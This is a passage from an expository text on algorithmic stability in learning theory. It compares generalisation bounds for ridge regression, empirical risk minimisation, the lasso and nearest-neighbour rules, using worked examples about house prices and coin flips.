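The weakness matters because a λ of about 1/√n is often a sensible choice. The penalty can raise the true error by an amount proportional to λ, while instability adds a term of order 1/(λn), and the total is smallest when the two are equal. With λ = 1/√n and the other constants as before, the 2002 margin is 9.8 for both 10,000 and 100 million examples.

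Sixteen years later, Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved a bound of the conjectured order. Let γ be the largest change in any loss when one example is replaced, so that γ is at most 2β. For a loss between 0 and 1, they showed that the gap is below

$$8\sqrt{\Big(2\gamma + \frac{1}{n}\Big)\ln\frac{8}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Their proof borrows from differential privacy, which designs procedures whose output reveals little about any one person's record. It imagines running the algorithm on many independent samples and selecting a run with nearly the largest gap, using a random selection rule that depends only slightly on any single example. The combined procedure is then stable too, so the selected run has a small expected gap. If the largest of many gaps is usually small, a large gap must be rare. The extra runs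 exist only in the proof, and nobody has to carry them out.

They also proved that the mean squared gap is at most 16γ² + 2/n. Their follow-up, *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019), reduced the margin to a constant times

$$\gamma\,\log n\,\log(n/\delta) + \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}.$$

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, shortened the proof and replaced log(n/δ) with log(1/δ). They also explained where the 2002 argument loses a factor of √n. The gap is an average of n terms, one for each training example, and each term fluctuates as the other examples vary. The covariance between any two terms is at most 4γ², so most of the fluctuations cancel, as the one-house changes did between two samples of 1,000 houses. The 2002 argument does not use this cancellation, so it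 would give the same bound even if all n terms fluctuated together.

Their proof groups the examples into pairs, then fours, then eights, and so on up to the whole sample. Each size of group contributes about the same amount, and the number of sizes is about log₂ n, which leaves one factor of log n in the bound. They asked whether it could be removed. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, removed it by handling all pairs of examples in one step instead of size by size. For a loss between 0 and M the margin is now a constant times

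$$\gamma\log(1/\delta) + M\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}.$$

They also constructed a uniformly stable algorithm whose gap matches this bound up to a constant factor, so uniform stability alone cannot give a much better bound. A refined version of their bound uses more information about the model. Its second term depends on how much the fitted model's loss varies between examples, so it is smaller for a model that is nearly always right.

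A bound with a better rate does not always give a smaller margin. The table gives the margins for ridge with λ = 1/√n and the constants used above, which make γ 0.04 for 10,000 examples and 0.0004 for 100 million. The mean square row uses Chebyshev's inequality, which turns a bound on a mean square into a bound on the probability of large values. The last two rows combine the constants in the papers' moment inequalities with Markov's inequality, which does the same for higher powers.

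| Bound | n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 | n = 100 million, δ = 0.05 | n = 100 million, δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 21 |
| 2018, high probability | 5.1 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 2018, mean square | 0.72 | 0.007 | 1.6 |
| 2019, one factor of log n | 155 | 3.0 | 14 |
| 2026, no factor of log n | 10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

With 10,000 examples, only the mean square bound is below 1, and its margin of 0.72 is still too large to be much use. With more data, it remains by far the best at δ = 0.05. The 2026 bound is better only when δ, the accepted risk of an unlucky sample, is very small, because its margin grows with log(1/δ) while Chebyshev's grows with 1/√δ. The newer bounds are therefore useful for guaranteeing thousands of models at once, which requires a tiny δ for each model.

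### Stability without accuracy

All of these bounds limit the gap between training and test error, not the error itself, so a stable algorithm can still predict badly, like the one that always predicts €100,000. Zhang's *Algorithmic Stability* works through ridge regression with no inputs, which predicts one number for everyone. The penalised fit is the sample average divided by 1 + λ. If no outcome exceeds B in absolute value, its uniform stability is at most 6B²/((1 + λ)n). A larger λ always makes it more stable.

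For the five houses, whose average price is €240,000, ridge regression predicts €120,000 with λ = 1 and €24,000 with λ = 9. Deleting one house changes the plain average by a mean of €6,000, the λ = 1 prediction by €3,000 and the λ = 9 prediction by €600. The training error rises from €24,000 for the plain average to €120,000 for λ = 1 and €216,000 for λ = 9. With λ in the millions, the prediction would be about zero for every sample, which is almost perfectly stable but useless for estimating prices.

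*Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (Chakraborty, Luo and Barber, 2026) defines worst-case stability as the requirement that replacing one example never changes the estimate by more than β. For several standard problems, the paper finds the smallest expected squared error that any estimator can guarantee under this requirement. Worst-case stability applies to predictions rather than losses, but it implies uniform stability when the loss is Lipschitz.

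Their general lower bound comes from comparing two sources of data. Suppose every house in one town sells for nothing, every house in another sells for €500,000, and we estimate a town's average price from 1,000 sales. Replacing the sales one at a time turns a sample from the first town into a sample from the second in 1,000 steps. If no step may move the estimate by more than €25, the two estimates differ by at most €25,000, although the true averages are €500,000 apart. The estimate is therefore wrong by at least €237,500 in at least one town. Always guessing €250,000 without looking at the data is hardly worse, since it is wrong by €250,000 in each town. The plain average can move by €500 per step, and it is exactly right for both towns.

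For averages of bounded data, the change from one regime to the other is abrupt. If the outcomes lie between −r and r, requiring β = 2r/n does not increase the error, because the plain average already meets it. If β must be r/(10n) or less, no estimator does much better than ignoring the data. For a single number, Chakraborty and colleagues give an exact formula for this trade-off, and one optimal estimator is the sample average divided by 1 + λ, the same shrinkage as in Zhang's example. Without any stability requirement, the best choice is λ = 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 examples. Raising λ from there to 0.1 lowers β by only about 8%, but it makes the worst-case squared error about 84 times as large.

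How much a stability requirement reduces accuracy depends on the problem and on the kind of stability. Chakraborty and colleagues also study average-case stability, which still has to hold for every data set but averages over which example is left out. For data with occasional extreme values, where only the typical (root-mean-square) size r is known, an estimator can reach the best possible accuracy with an average-case allowance of 24r/n. A worst-case allowance of about the same size rules out any useful estimate, because one extreme value can move an average a long way. To be stable in the worst case, an estimator has to cut off the extremes, and it needs an allowance of order r/√n to match the unconstrained accuracy. With 10,000 examples, that is about 100 times as large as r/n.

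The same happens when the aim is to estimate a curve at one input from noisy data. If the curve has a limited slope, the best methods effectively average the outcomes of about n^(2/3) nearby examples, or some 460 out of 10,000. Replacing one of those neighbours moves the estimate by about 1/460, and replacing any other example does not move it, so the average change over all the examples is about 1/10,000. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that no method avoids this. The best accuracy is possible when the average change is limited to order 1/n, but a limit on the worst-case change has to be of order n^(−2/3) to allow it. With a worst-case limit of order 1/n, no estimator does much better than a constant. A method that predicts from a small number of similar cases can therefore be very stable on average and as accurate as possible, but it cannot also meet the 1/n standard that the 2002 theorem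 needs.

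## Choosing one rule from a list: the theorem of Poggio and colleagues

Ridge regression is uniformly stable because its coefficients can change by small amounts and its penalty keeps those changes small. An algorithm that must pick one rule from a list cannot make small changes. Removing a training example either leaves its choice unchanged or makes it switch to another rule, which may disagree with the first on every input.

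The standard way to pick a rule from a list is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which returns a rule with the lowest training error. The analyst fixes the list before seeing the data, and it may be infinite. Least squares is ERM over all linear models. Ridge regression is not ERM, because it minimises the training error plus a penalty.

### Two rules and 101 coin flips

Suppose the list has two rules, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. The labels are fair coin flips, so each rule is wrong on half of all new examples. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Given 101 labels, ERM picks the rule that predicts the more common label.

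If we delete one example, the other 100 labels split evenly with a probability of about 8%, and both rules then have the same training error. If the algorithm breaks such ties in favour of "always 0", the deletion changes the rule in half of these cases, those where 1 had been ahead by 51 to 50. So about 4% of deletions change the rule, and with it every prediction.

Uniform stability must also hold on those 4%. When the rule flips, the loss changes by 1 at every example, so β is 1, the largest value possible, and more data does not reduce it. With β = 1 and 101 examples, the 2002 theorem of Bousquet and Elisseeff gives a margin of about 51 for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, made this point for every finite list, since an algorithm that can return two different rules must do so for some pair of samples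 that differ in one example.

Yet the actual gap averages only 0.04, and it is below 0.1 in about 95% of samples. The true error is exactly 0.5 whichever rule ERM picks, and the training error, which is the share of the rarer label, averages 0.46.

| Training examples | Deletions that leave a tie | Deletions that flip the rule | Average gap | Uniform stability β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 8% | 4% | 0.04 | 1 |
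| 10,001 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 1 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.08% | 0.04% | 0.0004 | 1 |

We can guarantee a small gap here without any notion of stability, because the list is short. For one fixed rule, the training error is an average of n independent losses. Hoeffding's inequality says that such an average falls ε or more below its expected value with probability at most $\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$. With k rules, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most k times as large. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule on the list satisfies

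$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 101 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.135 for two rules and 0.29 for a million. The bound holds for all the rules at once, so it applies whichever rule the algorithm picks and however easily a single example changes the choice.

### A condition at the deleted point

Counting the rules gives a generalisation bound for ERM over a short list, and uniform stability gives one for ridge regression. Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2003), in *Statistical Learning*, looked for one condition that would cover both kinds of algorithm. Tomaso Poggio was the corresponding author. The same four people published a short account in *Nature* in 2004. In the journal version, *Learning theory* (2006), they call the condition leave-one-out stability.

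Its main part is cross-validation leave-one-out stability, or CVloo stability. As before, $f$ is the model fitted on all n examples, $f_{-i}$ is the model fitted without example $z_i$, and $\ell$ is the loss, which lies between 0 and M. An algorithm is CVloo stable if, for every source of data and every i,

$$|\ell(f_{-i}, z_i) - \ell(f, z_i)| \le \beta_n \quad \text{with probability at least } 1 - \delta_n,$$

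where $\beta_n$ and $\delta_n$ both go to zero as n grows. This differs from uniform stability in two ways. It looks at the loss only at the deleted example, and it allows exceptions on a shrinking share of samples. For a bounded loss, it is equivalent to Bousquet and Elisseeff's pointwise hypothesis stability with an average change that goes to zero. So CVloo stability is a form of in-sample stability.

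ERM over the two constant rules meets the condition. With 101 examples, the loss at the deleted example stays the same in 96% of cases and rises from 0 to 1 in the other 4%, so we can take β = 0 and δ = 0.04.

The two companion conditions concern averages. They also allow rare exceptions:

- Eloo stability: deleting one example hardly changes the true error.
- EEloo stability: deleting one example hardly changes the training error, where each model's training error is measured on its own sample.

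Mukherjee and colleagues prove that if an algorithm ignores the order of its examples and meets all three conditions, its training error approaches its true error as n grows. This half of the result holds even if the algorithm does not use ERM or choose from a list of rules.

The proof bounds the average squared gap. Write R for the true error of $f$ and T for its training error. Then

$$(R - T)^2 = R(R - T) + T(T - R).$$

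Let $z'$ be a fresh example. On average, the R inside each bracket equals the loss of $f$ at $z'$. If we replace $f$ everywhere by the model fitted on the sample plus $z'$, then $z'$ is one of n + 1 training examples, and the new model's loss there is on average the same as at any other training example. Both products then average to zero. The replacement changes the loss at $z'$, the true error and the training error, and each of the three conditions limits one of these changes.

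Two small examples in the paper show that neither CVloo stability nor the pair of companion conditions is enough alone. In both, every label is 1. An algorithm that predicts 1 at its training inputs and 0 everywhere else meets both companion conditions. Its training error is always 0, but its true error is 1 if inputs never repeat. It is a version of the look-up algorithm for house prices, and it is not CVloo stable, because deleting a training point changes the prediction there from 1 to 0.

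The other example is stable at the deleted point but not elsewhere. If n is even, the algorithm predicts 1 at its training inputs and 0 everywhere else, and if n is odd it does the reverse. Deleting an example switches n between even and odd, and it also means the deleted input is no longer a training input. The two changes cancel, so the prediction there stays the same. Yet for every sample, either the training error is 0 and the true error is 1, or the training error is 1 and the true error is 0.

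That example also contradicts a claim by Bousquet and Elisseeff that pointwise hypothesis stability alone makes the training error reliable. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the mistake comes from treating the replacement of a training point as a deletion followed by an addition. The second step compares two models at $z_i$, neither of which was trained on $z_i$, and pointwise hypothesis stability does not bound the difference between them. Also assuming ordinary hypothesis stability, which bounds this difference, repairs the proof.

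The theorem gives an explicit margin, but a very weak one. For the two rules and 101 examples, it says that the gap is at most 0.6 with probability at least 0.4. With a million examples, the margin is 0.17 with probability 0.83, whereas counting the rules gives a margin of 0.0014 with probability 0.95. Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2005), in *Stability Results in Learning Theory*, bound the average squared gap by

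$$M(2\beta_{\text{CV}} + 4\beta_{\text{exp}} + 2\beta_{\text{emp}}) + \frac{M^2}{n},$$

where $\beta_{\text{CV}}$ is the average change in loss at the deleted example, and the other two are the root-mean-square changes in true error and training error. (The printed theorem lacks the first 2, but each half of its proof contributes one $\beta_{\text{CV}}$.) For 101 coin flips this limits the root-mean-square gap to 0.33, when it is really 0.05. These theorems are useful for deciding whether the training error will become reliable as data accumulate, but not for saying how reliable it is now.

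### What the condition means for ERM

The classical question about ERM is whether it is consistent, meaning that its true error approaches the lowest true error of any rule on the list as the sample grows. Mukherjee and colleagues require this for every source of data, at a common rate. They prove that ERM is consistent exactly when it meets the three conditions. For ERM, CVloo stability alone is enough, because consistent ERM also has the other two properties.

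The argument starts from the fact that deleting an example and refitting never lowers the loss at that example. The refitted $f_{-i}$ minimises the total loss on the other examples, so its loss there is no higher than that of $f$. If it also had a lower loss at $z_i$, it would have a lower total loss on the full sample, and ERM would not have returned $f$.

So for ERM the change at the deleted example is never negative. Since $f_{-i}$ has not seen $z_i$ and $f$ has, the average change is an expected true error minus an expected training error, as in the proof of the 2002 theorem:

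$$\mathbb{E}\,|\ell(f_{-i}, z_i) - \ell(f, z_i)| = \mathbb{E}\,R(f_{-i}) - \mathbb{E}\,T(f).$$

With 101 coin flips the right-hand side is 0.50 − 0.46 = 0.04, which is why the table's columns for flips and for the average gap agree.

Let $f^*$ be the best rule on the list. ERM's training error is no higher than that of $f^*$, whose expected training error is its true error $R(f^*)$. Putting this into the equation gives

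$$R(f^*) \le \mathbb{E}\,R(f_{-i}) \le R(f^*) + \mathbb{E}\,|\ell(f_{-i}, z_i) - \ell(f, z_i)|.$$

On average, then, the true error exceeds the best possible error by no more than the instability at the deleted point. If that instability goes to zero, ERM is consistent.

The proof in the opposite direction uses an older theorem that ERM is consistent for every source only if the largest gap over all rules on the list shrinks to zero, again at a common rate. The chosen rule's gap then shrinks too, and by the equation the instability does as well.

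The VC dimension of a list of yes-or-no rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The two constant rules have VC dimension 1, because they can give one input either label but cannot give two inputs different labels. Villa, Rosasco and Poggio (2013) state in *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* that ERM is CVloo stable if and only if the list is learnable, which for yes-or-no rules means that its VC dimension is finite. Mukherjee and colleagues report that if the dimension is infinite, then for every sample size there is some source of data on which the average change at the deleted point is above 1/8.

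Rakhlin and colleagues give an example of a list that is too rich. It contains every rule that predicts 1 at finitely many inputs and 0 everywhere else. If every label is 1, ERM can return the rule that predicts 1 only at the training inputs. That rule has no training error but is wrong at every new input. So the look-up algorithm can be a case of ERM, and it is ruled out because its list is too rich.

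Nearest neighbours and random forests do not choose from a fixed list in this way, so the equivalence between stability and consistency does not apply to them. Only the half of the theorem that holds for every algorithm could apply.

### Rare jumps and small jumps

CVloo stability allows an algorithm's rule to sometimes change completely when one example is deleted, provided this becomes rare as the sample grows. For ERM it does, because even closely matched rules usually differ by more errors than one example can change. Among 10,001 labels set by coin flips, the more common label typically leads by about 100. Deleting one example changes the lead by one, so it can change the rule only if the lead was one.

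If one rule in a finite list is truly better than the others, jumps are rarer still. Kutin and Niyogi note that the probability of a jump then falls exponentially with n. For example, if 60% of labels are 1, the probability that a deletion leaves a tie is about 1% with 101 examples and one in 30 billion with 1,001. Kutin and Niyogi extended McDiarmid's inequality, on which the 2002 theorem relies, to allow for such exponentially rare exceptions. This let them prove, without requiring uniform stability, that large gaps are exponentially unlikely.

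Other jumps are frequent but small. Suppose a town taxes every house above a certain floor area, and an algorithm has to find the cut-off from a list of taxed and untaxed houses. Any cut-off between the largest untaxed house and the smallest taxed one fits the data. In an example from Kutin and Niyogi, the algorithm picks a point in that interval that depends on the average floor area of all the listed houses, so nearly every change to the data moves the cut-off slightly. The prediction then flips for any possible house between the old cut-off and the new one. The largest change in loss over all possible houses is therefore 1 for almost every sample. At the deleted house, however, the prediction can flip only if that house was the largest untaxed or the smallest taxed one, so in a list of 100 houses this can happen for at most two deletions.

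Caponnetto and Rakhlin (2006), in *Stability Properties of Empirical Risk Minimization over Donsker Classes*, ask whether ERM's jumps become small or rare in general. They consider every rule whose training error is close to the lowest on the list, and measure the distance between two such rules by the typical difference between their losses on new examples. Their theorem covers lists for which a version of the central limit theorem holds for all the rules together, which for yes-or-no rules again means a finite VC dimension. As n grows, the largest distance between any two of the near-best rules goes to zero with high probability, even if several very different rules have the same expected loss.

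"Close to the lowest" has to mean closer than order 1/√n, because the two rules' training errors in the coin-flip example typically differ by about 1/√n. If near-best means within 1/√n of the lowest training error, both rules qualify in about 68% of samples, with 101 examples or with 10,001. If it means within 1/n, both qualify in 16% of samples of 101 and 1.6% of samples of 10,001. Deleting one example changes a training error by about 1/n, so it can make ERM switch only between rules whose training errors were this close.

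Caponnetto and Rakhlin conclude that the rule ERM fits has nearly the same losses on new examples when the number of changed training examples is much smaller than √n. Mukherjee and colleagues had left open whether consistent ERM also has hypothesis stability, the out-of-sample kind. The result partly settles that question by showing that it does for these lists.

The result does not cover a fresh sample, which changes all n examples. Two teams that each collect their own coin flips will pick opposite rules half the time, however much data they have. Their models and predictions then differ at every input, but each team's true error is 0.5 and its training error is close to that.

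### Accurate rules that fail the condition

Mukherjee and colleagues use "generalisation" to mean that the training error approaches the true error. An algorithm can lack this property and still predict as well as possible.

Suppose that 90% of labels are 1, whatever the input, and that no input occurs twice. No rule can then have a true error below 0.1. Take an algorithm that finds the more common label and predicts it everywhere except at the training inputs, where it returns the recorded label. With a reasonable amount of data, its true error is 0.1, the best possible. Its training error is 0, so the gap between the two errors is 0.1 however large the sample. When we delete a training example with label 0, the prediction at its input changes from right to wrong. This happens for 10% of deletions, so the algorithm is not CVloo stable.

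Stability is not necessary for a small gap either, if the algorithm is not ERM. Mukherjee and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicts 1 everywhere if n is even and 0 everywhere if n is odd. Deleting any one example therefore flips every prediction. But the rule does not depend on what the examples contain, so its training error is an average of independent losses and approaches the true error as n grows.

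For an algorithm that fits every training point exactly, the condition becomes almost empty. The loss $\ell(f, z_i)$ is zero, so

$$|\ell(f_{-i}, z_i) - \ell(f, z_i)| = \ell(f_{-i}, z_i).$$

Averaged over the sample, the right-hand side is the leave-one-out error. Calling such an algorithm CVloo stable therefore means that its leave-one-out error goes to zero, which cannot happen if the labels are noisy. We also learn nothing from the theorem beyond the number we put in. In the example above, the average change at the deleted point is 0.1, which is already the true error. The root-mean-square gap here also equals the true error, but the bound of Rakhlin and colleagues only limits it to about 0.45.

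The condition is informative for exact fits only when something else limits the leave-one-out error. For kernel models, the norm can do this. Many kernel models may fit the same data exactly. Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability*, show that the one with the smallest norm also has the smallest value of a bound on the CVloo change. ("Stability" in the title stands for the size of the change, so less of it is better.)

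A short calculation shows how the norm enters. Let $f$ be the smallest-norm model that fits all n examples and $f_{-i}$ the smallest-norm model that fits all but $z_i$. Then $f_{-i}$ is the projection of $f$ onto the functions that can be built from the other examples, and Pythagoras' theorem gives $\|f - f_{-i}\|^2 = \|f\|^2 - \|f_{-i}\|^2$. No prediction changes by more than κ times the norm of the difference, so

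$$\big(y_i - f_{-i}(x_i)\big)^2 \le \kappa^2\big(\|f\|^2 - \|f_{-i}\|^2\big).$$

The squared error at a new example is at most κ² times the amount by which fitting that example raises the squared norm. If the outcomes follow a function $f^*$ without noise, the norm cannot exceed $\|f^*\|$, because $f^*$ fits the data. So if examples arrive one at a time and we predict each before adding it, the squared errors sum to at most $\kappa^2\|f^*\|^2$. With κ = 1, $\|f^*\| = 10$ and 10,000 examples, the average squared error is at most 0.01. With noisy outcomes, the norm has to rise enough to fit the noise in each new example, and the bound on the average error no longer goes to zero.

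### Learning problems that are not predictions

The proof that consistent ERM must be stable requires the largest gap over the whole list to go to zero. This requirement is harmless for classification and regression, because nothing can be learned from a list without that property. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) showed that it is a real restriction in other problems. They use a general setting due to Vladimir Vapnik, in which the task is to choose an object, such as a set of cluster centres or a location, that minimises an expected loss. A problem is learnable if some algorithm's expected loss approaches the lowest possible for every source of data.

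In one of their examples, the task is to find the centre of a cloud of points when only some coordinates of each data point are revealed. The loss is the distance from the chosen centre to the data point, counting only the revealed coordinates. Suppose that every data point lies at the origin and each coordinate is revealed with probability one half. Choosing the origin gives zero loss. But if there are more than 2ⁿ coordinates, then with probability above 63% at least one is hidden in all n data points. For ten data points, just over a thousand coordinates are enough. ERM can then return a point at distance 1 from the origin along the hidden coordinate, with a training error of 0 and a true error of 0.5. With infinitely many coordinates, there is always a hidden one, whatever the sample size.

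This problem is learnable, although ERM fails on it. If we add a penalty (λ/2)‖h‖² on the chosen point h, as in ridge regression, replacing one example changes any loss by at most 4L²/(λn), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the penalised loss. If λ shrinks like 1/√n, the true error approaches the best possible. The penalty works by making the chosen point stable. The training errors of some points remain unreliable, because the hidden coordinate is still there.

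Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, in general, a problem is learnable if and only if some stable algorithm has a training error that approaches the lowest possible. "Stable" here means that, for every sample, replacing one training example changes the loss at any given example only slightly, averaged over which training example is replaced.

To show that a stable algorithm must exist, they take any algorithm that learns and run it on only √n of the n examples. With 10,000 examples, it uses 100 and ignores 9,900. Replacing an ignored example changes nothing, so the average change is small even if the original algorithm was very unstable. The new algorithm still learns, since √n grows without limit, but with 10,000 examples it is only as accurate as the original was with 100. The construction is therefore not a recommended way to analyse data.

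An algorithm can learn without being stable, and the theorem does not rule this out. Suppose the task is to choose a finite set of numbers, and the loss is 1 if the next number drawn is in the set and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that returns exactly the numbers in its sample has a training error of 1. If the numbers come from a continuous range, none of them will recur, so its true error is 0, the best possible. With one adjustment for repeated numbers, this algorithm learns from every source, although it is unstable and its training error can be as far from its true error as possible.

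### Sparse models

A sparse model uses only a few of the available inputs, so fitting one involves choosing from a list of possible sets of inputs. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) prove in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that a sparse algorithm cannot be algorithmically stable. The lasso is sparse, so it cannot be stable in this sense, while ridge regression is stable but not sparse.

The two surveyors from the regression example illustrate the conflict. Suppose their measurements agree exactly on 999 houses, which all lie one standard deviation above or below the average, and the price equals the shared measurement. On the last house, the first surveyor reports 1, the second reports 0, and the price is 1. With λ = 0.1, the lasso gives the first measurement a coefficient of 0.95 and the second a coefficient of 0. If the last house is replaced by one where the first surveyor reports 0 and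 the second reports 1, the two coefficients swap. The measurements are identical on the other 999 houses, so the last house alone determines which one gets the nonzero coefficient, and this would still be true with a million houses.

For a new house at (1, 0), the replacement moves the lasso's prediction from 0.95 to 0. Ridge regression with the same λ gives each measurement a coefficient of about 0.48, and its prediction at (1, 0) moves by only about 0.005. Uniform stability has to hold at such a house, so the lasso is not uniformly stable. But the replacement does not change the lasso's prediction for any new house on which the surveyors agree.

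The lasso can therefore have a small gap without uniform stability. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that its usual guarantees rely instead on the penalty keeping the sum of the absolute coefficients small. The training error is close to the true error simultaneously for all linear models with a small sum, so the bound holds whichever of them the algorithm returns, as with the two constant rules.

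Under the counting formula, choosing which inputs to use can add little to the margin. Suppose a rule predicts yes or no by a majority vote among 10 inputs chosen from 1,000, with a fixed answer for ties. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the 10 inputs, but the margin depends on that number only through its natural logarithm, which is about 54. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the true error of every such rule is at most its training error plus 0.053. This bound would hold even if deleting any one training example changed all 10 chosen inputs.

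## Nearest neighbours: stable predictions with zero training error

The one-nearest-neighbour rule predicts the outcome of a new case by copying the outcome of the most similar training case. Suppose a town taxes only some houses, and we have a list of houses with their tax status. To guess the tax status of another house, the rule finds the listed house closest to it in floor area and age and copies that house's status. The rule has no fitting step, and its model is the whole list plus a way of measuring distance. Every deletion from the list therefore removes part of the model, and two teams with separate lists have models with no entry in common.

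Counting the possible rules gives no bound for nearest neighbours, although it gave a good one for majority votes among 10 inputs. If no two listed houses have identical measurements, the nearest-neighbour method reproduces their labels, whatever they are. The rules it can return can therefore label sets of inputs of any size in every possible way, so their VC dimension is infinite. Any useful bound has to depend on how the method uses its data.

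### One deletion, at a new house and at a listed one

Deleting a listed house changes the prediction for a new house only if the deleted house was its nearest neighbour. Ties aside, each of the n listed houses is equally likely to be the nearest, so the probability that the deleted one was is 1/n. Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, prove this by dividing the input space into n regions, each containing the inputs closest to one training point. The probabilities of the regions add up to 1, so they average 1/n. This holds for any source of data, whether or not the predictions are accurate.

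The argument fails at the deleted house itself. Every listed house is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so deleting it always replaces its own label with the next nearest house's label as the prediction there.

How often that changes the prediction depends on the noise in the labels. Suppose that similar houses have the same tax status, but a clerk records each status wrongly with probability 20%, independently of the others. The training error is 0, because the rule returns every recorded label. For a new house, also labelled by the clerk, the prediction is wrong when exactly one of the two labels, the new house's or its neighbour's, was recorded wrongly. With a long enough list, this happens with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, while the best possible rule would have an error of 0.2.

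Cover and Hart found the general version of this limit in 1967 under some conditions on the data, and *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) proved it for every distribution of inputs and yes-or-no labels. If the lowest possible error is R*, the expected error of the nearest-neighbour rule approaches a limit of at most 2R*(1 − R*). More data does not bring it down to R*, because the rule copies the noise in the training labels. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) proves, under mild conditions, that if the rule can learn to sort inputs into certain groups, the labels it gives to new members of each group occur in about the same proportions as in the training data. For example, if 30% of the cats in a training set carry the label "object", the rule will label about 30% of new cats "object".

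With 10,000 listed houses, deleting one changes the prediction at that house 32% of the time and the prediction for a new house about 32 times in a million. As with the look-up algorithm, the first probability is n times the second.

If we add m houses to a list of n, the nearest neighbour of a new house is one of the added houses with probability m/(n + m), so doubling the list replaces half of all nearest neighbours. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* uses this ratio to bound the effect of m extra points for any number of neighbours. Up to m = n, the bound grows almost in proportion to m, so the effects of the extra points cancel little, unlike in the plain average. Two models trained on independent lists disagree on 32% of new houses, however long the lists are, although both have a true error of about 0.32.

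### Two bounds on the average squared gap

Bousquet and Elisseeff prove one bound for the leave-one-out error and one for the training error, and neither needs uniform stability. Let R be the true error of the fitted model $f$, $R_{\text{loo}}$ its leave-one-out error and T its training error, with a loss between 0 and M. Let $z$ be a new example, and let $f_{i \to z'}$ be the model fitted after a fresh example has replaced $z_i$. Then

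$$\mathbb{E}(R - R_{\text{loo}})^2 \le \frac{M^2}{2n} + 3M\,\mathbb{E}\,|\ell(f,z) - \ell(f_{-i},z)|,$$

$$\mathbb{E}(R - T)^2 \le \frac{M^2}{2n} + 3M\,\mathbb{E}\,|\ell(f,z_i) - \ell(f_{i \to z'},z_i)|.$$

The first bound uses hypothesis stability, the out-of-sample kind, which is the change in loss at a new example. The second uses the in-sample kind, which is the change in loss at a training example when that example is removed from the sample.

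For the nearest-neighbour rule with 10,000 examples and a loss of 0 or 1, the change in the first bound is at most 1/10,000. The average squared gap between the leave-one-out error and the true error is therefore at most 0.00005 + 0.0003 = 0.00035, so the two are typically within about 0.019 of each other. The change in the second bound is 0.32, so the typical gap between training error and true error is only guaranteed to be at most 0.98. The actual gap is 0.32, so even a sharper theorem could not make the training error useful here.

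The leave-one-out error tests n models, none of which is $f$ itself. Hypothesis stability ensures that these models have nearly the same loss as $f$ at a typical new example. As Rakhlin and colleagues point out, their errors must occur in the same places as those of $f$, not just have the same average.

A rule can have perfect error stability and still have a leave-one-out error far from its true error. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, and the rule predicts 0 everywhere if the training sample contains an even number of 1s and 1 everywhere if it contains an odd number. Its true error is always 0.5, so its error stability is perfect. If the full sample has an even number of 1s, then after one example is left out, the remaining examples have an odd number exactly when the missing label is 1. The refitted rule therefore always predicts the missing label correctly, and the leave-one-out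 error is 0. If the full sample has an odd number of 1s, every such prediction is wrong and the leave-one-out error is 1. Deleting a 1 flips every prediction, and on average half the labels are 1s, so the rule has no useful hypothesis stability.

Let β₁ be the hypothesis stability and β₂ the pointwise hypothesis stability. Using Chebyshev's inequality, Bousquet and Elisseeff show that each of these holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

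$$R \le R_{\text{loo}} + \sqrt{\frac{M^2 + 6Mn\beta_1}{2n\delta}}, \qquad R \le T + \sqrt{\frac{M^2 + 12Mn\beta_2}{2n\delta}}.$$

Mukherjee and colleagues found a mistake in the proof of the second inequality. Elisseeff and colleagues corrected it by redefining β₂ as the effect of replacing $z_i$, measured at $z_i$. Both versions of β₂ are about 0.32 for the nearest-neighbour rule. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.084 for the leave-one-out error and 6.2 for the training error.

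The same split appears in prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain, say, 90% of new outcomes. If the nearest-neighbour rule predicts house prices, one way to build an interval is to take the predicted price plus or minus a distance that 90% of the training errors do not exceed. These errors are all zero, so the interval has no width and practically never contains the new price. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* shows that an interval built from the leave-one-out errors instead contains the new price with probability at least 0.9 − 2√(k/n), where k is the number of neighbours. For one neighbour and 10,000 houses, that is 88%. The proof uses only one property of the rule, that a random deletion leaves the neighbours of a new house unchanged with probability 1 − k/n.

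### More neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour rule takes a majority vote among the k closest training examples. A training example votes on its own prediction, but its vote decides the result only if the other k − 1 votes are tied. The table shows the effect for the clerk's 20% noise, assuming that a house and its neighbours have the same true tax status. The last two columns give the square roots of the two bounds for 10,000 examples, calculated from the average changes in loss.

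| Neighbours | Training error | True error | Deletions that change the prediction at the deleted house | Typical gap allowed, training error | Typical gap allowed, leave-one-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 32% | 0.98 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10% | 0.55 | 0.012 |
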